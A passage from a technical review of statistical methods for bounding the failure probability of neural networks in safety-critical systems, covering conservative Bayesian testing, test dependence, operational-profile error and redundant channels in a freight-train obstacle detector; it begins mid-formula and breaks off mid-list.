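t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For example, let e be one in 100,000 and b one in 10,000. The number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence depends on t:

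| Prior confidence that p is at most one in 100,000 | Clean tests needed to claim one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires about 30,000 tests, so in this example the prior reduces the number of tests needed only if t is above about 56%. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, it takes 69 million miles without a fatality, instead of 275 million, to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

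Most of the assurance in the 8,300-test case comes from the prior. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means moving from odds of nine to one to odds of nineteen to one, so the tests only roughly double the odds. A network with p just above one in 10,000 would pass all 8,300 tests 44% of the time. If the assessor had no good reason for the initial 90%, passing the tests would be very weak evidence that p is below one in 10,000.

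The prior helps less as e approaches b. If e is 0.00005, the assessor needs about 15,000 tests, and if it is 0.00009, about 75,000. If e equals b, the terms (1 − e)ⁿ and (1 − b)ⁿ cancel, and the confidence stays at t however many tests the network passes, because as far as the assessor knows, a good network could be almost exactly as likely to fail as a bad one. For a claim stricter than e, the worst-case confidence is zero, since every network the assessor considers good might have p = e.

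An engineer calculating the risk of a whole system needs a single number for the chance of failure on the next demand. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that p is at most 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.0105, because the remaining 1% could be the probability that the system always fails. After 50 demands without failure, this worst-case chance drops to 0.00057. With more such demands, it approaches 0.0005 but never falls below it.

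The worst prior for this number differs from the worst prior for a claim about b. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives an overly optimistic result.

### When a failure occurs

A failure during testing changes which prior gives the lowest confidence that the network is good. After tests without failure, it is the prior in which good networks have the highest failure probability they can have, p = e. After a failure, it may be one in which good networks hardly ever fail, because the failure is then strong evidence that the network is not good. If the assessor's beliefs allow p to be zero for every good network, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

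The assessor therefore also has to justify a floor, the lowest value p could have. In the example with 90% prior confidence, suppose the floor is one in 50 million. If the network fails once, the number of tests needed rises from 8,300 to about 93,000. The classical calculation for one failure gives only 47,400.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal for cars. They considered a claim that the fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers, with 43 fatalities on record. Supporting that claim takes about 5 billion miles under the classical method and 79 billion under the conservative one with 90% prior confidence.

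A developer who repairs the fault may want to discard the old record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier research showing that it is more cautious to keep that record, including the failure, and assume that the repair made no difference. They calculate how many demands are needed to show a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46 correctly. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, it takes 4,602 demands in total with no failures and 9,229 with one. If the assessor justifies only the probability that p falls in each of three ranges, using the same probabilities as before, the conservative totals are 46,861 and 52,320. For some choices of range, no number of further demands without failure is enough once a failure has occurred.

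### Where prior confidence in a network could come from

For conventional software, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing t on the quality of development and verification, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. In their driving example, the 90% could come from simple safety channels that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The 90% is confidence in the whole car, and it does not transfer to the network.

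For a trained network, code review, neuron coverage and proofs limited to inputs near test images offer little support for t. A proof over the whole range of inputs would be better evidence, but developers can usually obtain one only for networks with few inputs.

A developer could use the record of earlier networks built in the same way. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such networks have p below one in 100,000, the developer would need 29 successes out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. By the rule of three, each success would require 300,000 demands without failure, or 8.7 million in total. This would save only about 22,000 tests on the next network, so it isn't worthwhile unless the earlier networks have already handled those demands in service. The assessor would also have to argue that the new network belongs to the same population as the earlier ones, despite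 its different training data or design.

Earlier tests of the same network can also support t, but the assessor must not count them again among the n. Reaching 90% confidence in a failure probability of at most one in 100,000 by testing alone takes about 230,000 tests without failure, far more than the 30,000 that would support the weaker claim directly.

The remaining source is expert judgement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends turning experts' opinions into probabilities with formal methods that American nuclear risk assessments have used. These methods make a judgement easier to examine and less prone to bias, but they cannot supply experience that the experts lack. The paper advises repeating the calculation with every value of t that remains defensible.

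The freight detector's network may not achieve a long record without failure. Peleska and colleagues assumed a miss rate of 2%, and a network with that rate has only a 13% chance of passing 100 tests. The complete detector is more likely to achieve a record long enough to be useful, because its other channels can catch what the network misses.

### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that the result of one test does not influence the next. If a tester takes 8,300 images from a few sunny afternoons on one line, a network that handles the first image well will probably handle the others well too, so the sample contains much less information than its size suggests. A fault in the program that checks the answers has a similar effect, because it may hide every failure.

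*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may not be independent. Its model has a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. If this probability is higher than p, failures come in clusters and the tests are positively dependent. In the worst case, every test has the same result as the first, so a network with p just above b passes the series with probability 1 − b, however long the series is.

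Let w be the assessor's prior probability that the tests are positively dependent. As long as w is no larger than 1 − t, the worst-case confidence after n clean tests becomes

t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t − w)(1 − b)ⁿ + w(1 − b)].

The last term does not shrink as n grows. The results below use the earlier values of t, e and b, and a 1% doubt about dependence.

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
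|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 45,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 300,000 | practically 100% | 82% |
| 500,000 | practically 100% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.4% |

Confidence peaks at about 45,000 tests and then falls, even if the network never fails. A network with a failure probability of p = 0.00001 per test has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests, so a clean record that long begins to suggest that the test is defective rather than that the network is good.

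Confidence falls partly because the method makes the pessimistic assumption that every good network has exactly p = e. Most people who saw a million clean tests would also consider that p might be far below e, but an assessor who wants to count this possibility has to justify a prior probability for it. If the software might have no faults, Salako and Zhao show that confidence keeps rising, though not to 100%. They consider fault-free software plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for the machine-learning software in a car.

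When the required confidence is high, a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without failure support a failure probability of at most 0.000047 with 99% confidence if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% prior probability of positive dependence, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. This happens because the 100,000 tests reduce the weight of a network with a failure probability of 0.00001 by nearly two thirds but hardly change the weight of a perfectly dependent series. The 0.35% doubt can therefore grow to 1%, which is all that a 99% claim allows.

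A few failures can help here, because a perfectly dependent series would contain either no failures or only failures. Once some isolated failures have occurred, enough tests without failure can bring the confidence close to 100%, provided the prior doubt about dependence was not too large. A tester could get part of this benefit by inserting images that the network is known to miss and checking that the test program records them as failures. This would reveal a test program that overlooks failures, but not a sample of images that is too easy.

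### Failure records that omit the type of failure

A record may also contain too little detail about the failures. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). A detailed record gives the number of each kind of failure, while a coarse one gives only the total.

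They derived the worst-case confidence in a claim about the total failure probability, for both kinds of record and for two kinds of prior belief. In the first kind of belief, the assessor can justify a lower bound only on the total, and in the second, a separate lower bound for each type.

In the example, the assessor is 90% confident that the total is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and the floor for each type is 10⁻¹⁵. As long as the monitor has not failed, all four combinations of record and belief require the same number of clean decisions. Then the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions, and the assessor wants to regain 95% confidence in the same claim. With the coarse record, this takes about ten billion further clean decisions. With a detailed record and separate floors, it takes about ten trillion. With a detailed record and only a total floor, no number of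 further clean decisions is enough.

A failure can count more heavily against a monitor when the record shows whether it was a false positive or a false negative. Suppose it was a false negative. The assessor has to consider that a good monitor might have a low total failure probability made up almost entirely of false positives. Such a monitor would hardly ever produce a false negative, so the failure counts heavily against the possibility that the monitor is good. If the assessor has a lower bound only on the total failure probability, the probability of a false negative could even be zero, and the failure would then rule that monitor out completely. If the record shows only that a failure occurred, either type would match it, so the same monitor would be more likely to produce that record.

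The gap of a thousand is an extreme case, because after so many clean decisions the claim is only about 1% weaker than the prior goal. The gap is small in the earlier example, where the claim is ten times weaker than the goal. With a floor of one in 100 million for each type (one in 50 million in total), the claim requires about 93,000 tests after a single failure if the record is coarse and 111,000 if it is detailed. But if the assessor can justify only the total floor, the detailed record again makes the claim impossible. An assessor should therefore focus most on whether there is evidence for a floor on each type.

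The conservative method guarantees the worst result only for the data and statistical model it is given, so an assessor who applies it to a coarse record has not necessarily assumed the worst throughout. For any single prior, the confidence from the coarse record is a weighted average of the confidences from the possible detailed records, so at least one of those is as low or lower. Salako and Muhammad propose working out the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of failure types and taking the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

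This remedy may be stricter than necessary. In the example with one failure, the worst-case confidence falls whether the assessor learns that it was a false positive or a false negative. Under any single prior, the confidence before learning the type is an average of the two possible confidences afterwards, so it could not fall in both cases. The method uses a different prior for each case, one in which good monitors hardly ever give false positives and one in which they hardly ever give false negatives. An assessor who could rule out either prior would not have to accept such low confidence.

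The tolerable hazard rate for a freight train's obstacle detector covers missed obstacles, which can cause a collision, but not needless stops, which delay the train. A log that counts the two together cannot show how often the detector fails dangerously.

The type can be hard to record. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by replaying the sensor data in a simulation, and the answer depends on how the simulation models other road users. Salako and Muhammad's theorems assume that the type is recorded correctly.

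## Combining verified, tested and unexamined inputs in one estimate

A developer may have proofs for some inputs, clean tests for others and no evidence about the rest. To combine them, an assessor can divide the possible inputs into cells that do not overlap and together contain every input. Let wᵢ be the probability, under the operational profile, that the next demand falls in cell i, and fᵢ the probability that the network fails on a demand from that cell. Then

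p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

This follows from the rules of probability and assumes nothing about the network. The assessor needs an upper limit on each fᵢ, which depends on the evidence:

| Evidence about the cell | Upper limit on fᵢ |
|---|---|
| A proof that covers the whole cell | 0 |
| n random tests without failure | 3/n, with 95% confidence |
| Known failures | The limit from random tests within the cell, or 1 without such tests |
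| None | 1 |

A verifier's counterexample counts as a known failure. Treating an unexamined cell as certain to fail is pessimistic, because the network probably handles many inputs in that cell correctly, but a lower failure probability would need evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose proofs cover 70% of use, 100,000 clean tests cover another 29.9%, and nobody has examined the remaining 0.1%. The limit is

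p ≤ 0.7 × 0 + 0.299 × 3/100,000 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001009.

The unexamined inputs contribute 99% of this. If the testers had drawn their 100,000 demands at random from the whole profile, about 100 would have come from the unexamined part. They must therefore have had no access to some kinds of demand, perhaps because nobody had photographed obstacles in snow. An assessor who overlooked this and applied the rule of three to all use would claim a limit of 0.00003 without evidence about the missing kinds of demand.

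When several cells have clean tests, adding their separate limits is too pessimistic. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived a better rule. With nᵢ tests in cell i, the network passes all of them with a probability of about e^−(n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + …). For 95% confidence, the assessor has to consider every combination of failure probabilities that gives at least a 5% chance of passing, which means that n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + … is at most 3. The worst combination puts all the failures in the cell with the largest ratio of use to tests, so

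p ≤ 3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ.

The rule requires at least three tests in that cell. If the tests match the profile, every ratio is 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the limit is the usual 3/N for any number of cells. A cell without tests adds its whole weight wᵢ to the limit for the others.

With this rule, the developer can compare the value of different kinds of further work:

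| Further work | Limit on p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001009 |
| Run ten times as many clean tests on the part already tested | 0.001001 |
| Extend the proofs from 70% to 90% of use, over inputs already tested | 0.001009 |
| Prove half of the unexamined inputs safe | 0.000509 |
| Run 335 clean tests on random unexamined inputs | 0.000009 |

Extending the proofs to more of the tested inputs does not help by itself, because it reduces the remaining tested inputs and the number of tests on them in the same proportion. The 335 tests reduce the limit more than a hundredfold, but the developer must know which demands were missing from the first collection and obtain realistic, correctly labelled examples of them.

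Proofs reduce the number of tests needed if the tester concentrates on inputs the proofs don't cover. For a network working alone, the freight detector's limit of 1.2 failures per million demands would require 2.5 million tests without a failure. If 70% of use were proved safe, 750,000 such tests on the other 30% would be enough, provided the unexamined share of use was also well below 1.2 in a million.

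The weights are estimates too. If 10 of 10,000 recorded demands fall outside every examined cell, the observed share is 0.1%, but its 95% upper limit is 0.17%.

### When the proofs may be wrong

In their safety framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues count every input outside the proved regions as a possible failure, which gives a limit ε on p. They attach a confidence θ to that limit because the verifier may have a bug, or a proved region may contain inputs whose correct answer differs from the one in the proof. The assessor can use θ as the prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference and add the evidence from operation. How to set θ remains an open problem. Besides expert judgement, Zhao and colleagues suggest using statistics on how reliable verification tools have been.

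Suppose the assessor in the worked example is 99% confident in the proofs. If the proofs are wrong, the network could at worst fail on every input they cover. This possibility adds at most 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 to the expected failure probability, seven times what the unexamined inputs add. Proving more regions with the same verifier would not reduce the doubt, because one bug could invalidate all the proofs.

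Testing the proved inputs as well limits the risk from faulty proofs. If the network passes 10,000 random tests on those inputs, they contribute at most 0.7 × 3/10,000 = 0.00021 to the failure probability, even if the proofs are worthless. The limit for the whole network is then 0.00121, only about a fifth higher than with perfect proofs.

### Estimating every cell from data

For most networks, proofs cover far less than 70% of use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) therefore estimates the failure probability in each cell by sampling. It extends a method first described in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2021).

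Their main illustration is a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Entrants train a network to separate two classes of points in a square with sides of length 1, and then state an upper limit on its failure probability. The points could represent red and green signals. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Learn the operational profile. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on each recorded point and averages the curves, which gives a probability density for the whole square.
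2. Split the input space. Dong and colleagues used the distances between points of different classes to estimate how large a cell can be without containing both. They obtained 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
3. Estimate the failure probability in each cell. The recorded points in a cell determine its correct label. If a cell is empty, the network classifies random points from it, and the majority answer becomes the label. The share of random points on which the network disagrees with the label is the estimate of fᵢ. A cell with recorded points of both classes gets fᵢ = 1.
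4. Multiply each cell's fᵢ by its weight wᵢ and add up the results.
5. Attach a confidence level. Each estimate has a variance V and a mean E. If the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is the sum over all cells of E(f)²V(w) + E(w)²V(f) + V(f)V(w). Adding 1.96 times the square root of this to the estimate gives an upper limit with 97.5% confidence.

The estimate was 0.004891, with an upper limit of 0.004899. The published variance of 0.000004 gives that limit only if it is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the upper limit would be about 0.0088.

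On separate test data, the same network was wrong 1.8% of the time, 3.7 times the estimate. If the test points follow the same profile, both figures measure the same thing, and the narrow confidence range is misleading. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the network is robust. The gap could also result from how the method treats empty cells. A network that is wrong throughout an empty cell agrees with its own majority answer, so the method records no failures there. The results for two other artificial data sets fit this explanation. With sparse data, the test error was 8% and the estimate 0.8%. With dense data, which leave fewer cells empty, the figures were 0.79% and 0.52%.

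Dong and colleagues list the assumptions behind their method and discuss how each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | New data may contain a closer pair |
| The data are a random sample from the operational profile | Developers often collect similar numbers of each type of object |
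| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label | The estimated distance may be too large |
| The network does better than random guessing in every cell | It may be almost always wrong in some regions |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Natural changes, such as those in lighting, may follow another pattern |
| The estimates for cells and weights are independent | One badly chosen smoothing setting affects every weight |
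| For images, the choice of sampled regions causes most of the uncertainty | The estimates for the profile or the regions may themselves be poor |

They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Simple random testing does make fewer assumptions, however. It requires a representative sample with correct labels, but not a minimum distance between classes or labels for empty cells. It also needs many more labelled inputs to support a low failure probability.

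### Scaling up to images

An image has far too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximate image from them. They learn the operational profile from the compressed images, using 8 numbers per image for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

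Each reconstructed image becomes the centre of a region in which every pixel value can change by a limited amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.3 for the digits and 0.1 for the photographs. The method picks k regions at random and estimates the share of each that the network gets wrong, with a sampling technique designed for rare events. It then takes the average, weighted by the profile:

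p ≈ (w₁f₁ + … + w_k f_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

Dividing by the sampled weights assumes that all other inputs fail at the same average rate as the sampled regions. An image unlike anything in the data therefore has no effect on the estimate, whereas in the worked example it would count as a failure.

Dong and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer trains on images altered to cause mistakes.

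| Images and training | Error on test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds. A developer's choice of network would therefore depend on which of the two measures they trusted. The estimate is relevant if the images in service contain random pixel noise of up to 0.1, about 25 of the 255 steps in a normal image. If the camera produces much less noise, the test error is probably a better guide. For the ordinary network on the digits, the estimate is about a fiftieth of the test error, partly because the profile gave the regions very unequal weights.

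The method has also been used on object detectors for two vehicles. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability. For a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, it reduced average precision, a common accuracy score for detectors, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy may make the detector less reliable overall.

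They also assessed a medical decision tree with 11 inputs and got results equivalent to those from 100,000 plain random samples. This supports the sampling technique but does not test whether the method works for images.

### Separate estimates for each driving situation

Cells can also be conditions that an engineer would recognise, such as rain at night. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions and updates it with data from the field. While these data are collected, the network can run in shadow mode, processing real camera images without controlling the vehicle.

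For each situation, the method records r successes and s failures. With its standard settings,

expected success rate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no data, the expected rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. If the vehicle cannot determine which situation it is in, the method divides the observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. A failure in conditions that are 80% likely to be rain and 20% likely to be dry counts as 0.8 failures in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. To get an overall estimate, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs.

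In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates had converged on the true rates after 5,000 observations. Herd and colleagues then tested a detector on 10,000 images from a public collection of driving scenes. The table shows how many of the people in the images the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
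| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

If the detector were as good in fog as it is overall, and missed each person independently, it would miss 17 or more of 22 people less than once in 10,000 trials. The people may come from only a few images, though, which would weaken the evidence. Fog at dawn or dusk accounts for only 0.09% of the people in the data, so it hardly affects the overall miss rate, but it would matter a great deal to a railway on a foggy coast.

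Combining the situations gave the same overall success rate as pooling the data, but about 21 times the uncertainty. The combined estimate accounts for the lack of data on rare situations and for doubt about how often each situation occurs.

The estimates for rare situations are sensitive to errors in the record. Suppose 1% of the clear daytime cases are mistakenly recorded as fog at dawn or dusk. This adds about 42 cases, mostly successes, to the original 22. The expected success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. In this calculation, such mistakes lead to overconfidence, contrary to what Herd and colleagues conclude.

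Dividing the data too finely can also raise the estimated failure probability. Ten conditions with four possible values each make 1,048,576 situations, so 100,000 observations would leave more than 90% of them empty, each with an expected success rate of 0.5. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a similar rule, in which a class with t clean tests has an expected failure probability of 1/(2 + t). For 100,000 clean tests in a single class, the estimate is 0.00001. Splitting the same tests equally among 1,000 equally common classes raises it to 0.0098, while Bishop and Povyakalo's limit is 0.00003 in both cases. The estimate rises because each class starts with an expected failure probability of one half, and the results in one class do not affect the estimate for any other.

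Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate also leaves out situations nobody has thought of. An assessor could add a cell for these and count it as failing. Good–Turing estimation can be used to estimate this cell's weight, but not nearly as precisely as a railway needs.

### An error in the operational profile

All these estimates depend on the weights given to each group of inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% if 90% of the test images are cats, and 86% if 90% are dogs. With the proportions found in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

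Wiesbrock proposes building an explicit model of the conditions in which a system will operate, with automatic trains as the main example. Engineers specify how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. Testers can then draw representative tests from the model or recalculate old results with new weights. The calculation is only as accurate as the frequencies the engineers supply.

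The total variation distance measures how far an assumed profile Q is from the true profile Q′:

d = ½ Σ |Q(x) − Q′(x)|, summed over all inputs x.

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two profiles give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which the network fails form one such set, D. Its probability is p under the assumed profile and p′ under the true one, so

p′ ≤ p + d.

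The same limit holds if the network fails on each input with some probability between 0 and 1. This follows from a standard result stated in *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020).

The worst case occurs when the network fails on exactly the inputs that are more common than the assessor assumed. Suppose the assessor expects snow in 1% of demands, but the true figure is 3% and the profiles otherwise agree. Then d is 0.02. If the network fails on every obstacle in snow, its failure probability is 0.02 higher than the assessor calculated.

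A claim of one failure in ten million demands therefore needs a profile accurate to about 10⁻⁷, unless the assessor has some other argument. If 1% of demands are snowy, measuring that share so precisely would take about 10¹² observations.

The profile may also depend on the system. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguish conditions the system does not affect, such as the weather, from those it does, such as the behaviour of people who try to defeat its safety measures. For the second kind, they suggest assuming the worst behaviour that is reasonably possible. They also warn that differences between a simulator and the real world can lead developers to underestimate the risk.

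### Claims that depend less on the profile

The limit p + d allows for a network that always fails in the conditions the assessor underestimated. If evidence shows that the failure probability in every cell is at most f_max, an error of d in the weights adds at most d × f_max. With f_max = 0.001, an error of d = 0.0001 adds at most one in ten million to the failure probability. Similarly, in the cats and dogs example, the mix with 90% cats differs from the German one by d = 0.33, but the accuracy changes by only 3.3 percentage points because the two error rates differ by only 10 points.

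Bishop and Povyakalo show that extra tests can protect against an uncertain operational profile. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, which supports an upper limit of 0.001 on its probability of failure, with 95% confidence. The rarest class has only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class's share in real use is 10 percentage points higher, the limit rises to 0.040. Another 300 tests without failure in that class reduce the limit to 0.0022, and 300 more in every class, 1,500 in all, bring it back to 0.001.

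The most cautious approach is to test each class as though every input in use came from it. If the network passes 3/q tests in each class, the limit q holds for any mixture of the classes. To meet the freight detector's target, a network working alone would have to pass 2.5 million tests in each class. The assessor would still have to show that the tests within each class are representative and that no class is missing.

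A proof that covers a whole cell holds however often the cell occurs. The operator can reduce a cell's weight, for example by not running driverless trains in fog. The weight then depends on how reliably the railway detects fog and stops the trains.

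## From the network's error rate to the system's hazard rate

The tolerable hazard rate applies to the complete detector and is given per hour, so an assessor has to convert the network's failure probability per demand into a rate for the whole system. Gleirscher and colleagues do this for their freight train, assuming that each of the detector's six channels misses one obstacle in 25. They calculate that all six miss the same obstacle about once in 330,000 years.

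### One module with two channels

The detector's basic unit is a module with two channels, one running the trained network and the other running conventional image-processing software. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the two channels are not linked.

A voter compares the channels' outputs and chooses the safer one. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module. If the channels give different distances, the voter passes on the shorter one. If the channels disagree for long, the voter reports a fault. The module therefore misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it or the voter malfunctions.

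### The fault tree and the Markov model

A fault tree starts from the hazard, here a false all-clear, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In one branch, the channels disagree and a hardware fault stops the voter from handling the disagreement. In another, both channels fail together, because both cameras produce bad images or both programs fail to detect the obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues require SIL 4 for the voter and the other conventional parts, so they count only random hardware faults and the channels' systematic misses.

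They then calculate the probabilities with a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to the next, which depends only on the current state. When an image contains an obstacle, the network channel moves to "clear" with probability pₙ and to "obstacle" with probability 1 − pₙ. The conventional channel does the same with its own miss probability, p_c. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a missed obstacle without a warning. It keeps pₙ and p_c as symbols, so the result is a formula into which an assessor can later put measured values.

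In simplified form, if the channels miss obstacles independently,

P(module misses) ≈ pₙ × p_c + P(exactly one channel misses) × P(voter fails dangerously).

If both miss probabilities are 0.04, the first term is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. For 7.7% of obstacles, one channel misses and the other does not, so a voter that fails dangerously once in a million votes adds less than 10⁻⁷. Gleirscher and colleagues also report that sensor and voter faults play no significant role in the result.

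### From demands to hours

If K demands arrive per hour and the system fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, use this conversion for software that runs many times a second. It means that the failure rate per hour is K × p. The freight detector meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, so K is 2/24, and a single module has a hazard rate of

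2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one missed obstacle in about 7,500 hours. The 2023 paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which does not follow from its inputs. Peleska and colleagues give the correct figure in their later report. The 2023 figure is about half the correct one, possibly because the model treated half of the demands as degraded images, which the sensors would report. The mistake does not affect the final result, which Gleirscher and colleagues calculate directly from 0.0016.

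Peleska and colleagues assume ten images per second, so a train that approaches an obstacle for 20 seconds takes 200 pictures of it. The calculation treats the whole approach as a single demand. This simplification is pessimistic if the network often detects an obstacle in a later picture after missing it in an earlier one, but it makes little difference if the cause of the miss persists throughout the approach.

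### Three modules

No single module comes close to the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so Gleirscher and colleagues combine three. The networks have different training and the conventional channels use different software. A second voter stops the train unless all three modules agree, so the detector gives a false all-clear only if all six channels miss the obstacle. If they do so independently, the hazard rate is

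2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times below the limit.

| Design | Probability of a miss per demand | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Any one channel can stop the train, so if each wrongly reported an obstacle on 1% of clear stretches, independently of the others, the train would stop on nearly 6% of them. Peleska and colleagues suggest that, once the channels improve, the train could proceed when two of the three modules report a clear track. With the present figures, this rule would give a hazard rate of 2/24 × 3 × 0.0016², or 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each channel's miss rate would have to fall from 0.04 to about 0.025 to meet the limit.

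The figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ also excludes dangerous faults in the second voter, which adding modules does not reduce. SIL 4 permits up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, about 30 times the calculated rate for the six channels. The total rate including the voter would still be below this limit, but the voter could account for most of that rate.

### Where the 0.04 comes from

The 0.04 miss rate is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published error rates that neither kind of channel could yet achieve a miss rate below 0.02, and chose 0.04 for both. According to Peleska and colleagues, railway experts found the model's inputs plausible. The authors intend their statistical test, based on the coupon collector's puzzle, to supply this number eventually, but they have not yet applied it to real railway obstacles.

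Each channel's exact miss rate hardly matters if the channels are independent. Six channels that each missed one obstacle in ten would have a hazard rate of 2/24 × 0.1⁶, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still within the limit. This low rate comes almost entirely from multiplying the six miss probabilities, which is valid only if the misses are independent.

### If the channels share some misses

The probability that two channels both miss an obstacle equals the product of their miss probabilities plus a correction for dependence. Butler and Finelli show how large this correction can be. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second and follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², even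 with the same individual failure rates.

For the freight detector, suppose that a share s of each channel's misses are obstacles that all six channels miss. The hazard rate is then at least

s × 0.04 × 2/24 ≈ 0.0033 × s per hour.

| Share of misses common to all channels | Hazard rate per hour | Average time between false all-clears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 330,000 years |
| 0.00003 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
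| 0.001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 34 years |
| 0.01 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 years |
| 0.1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 125 days |

To meet the limit, the channels can share no more than about one in 33,000 of their misses. If they share one in ten, the hazard rate is about a million times the published figure. Adding more channels that miss the same cases would not help.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant channels for one shared reason. Gleirscher and colleagues discuss bad weather, which can spoil the images from every camera at once. They expect the sensors to detect fog because successive images are identical and contain no discernible shapes, and to detect snow or a sandstorm because the images look like white noise. The train would then stop. But a light mist could hide a grey boulder while leaving the rails and trees visible, and neither check would detect a problem.

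### Whether a test could show independence

Apart from weather and hardware, Gleirscher and colleagues see one remaining source of dependence, which is that the two programs in a module may evaluate images in similar ways. They propose a test for this:

1. Run both channels on the same sequence of images.
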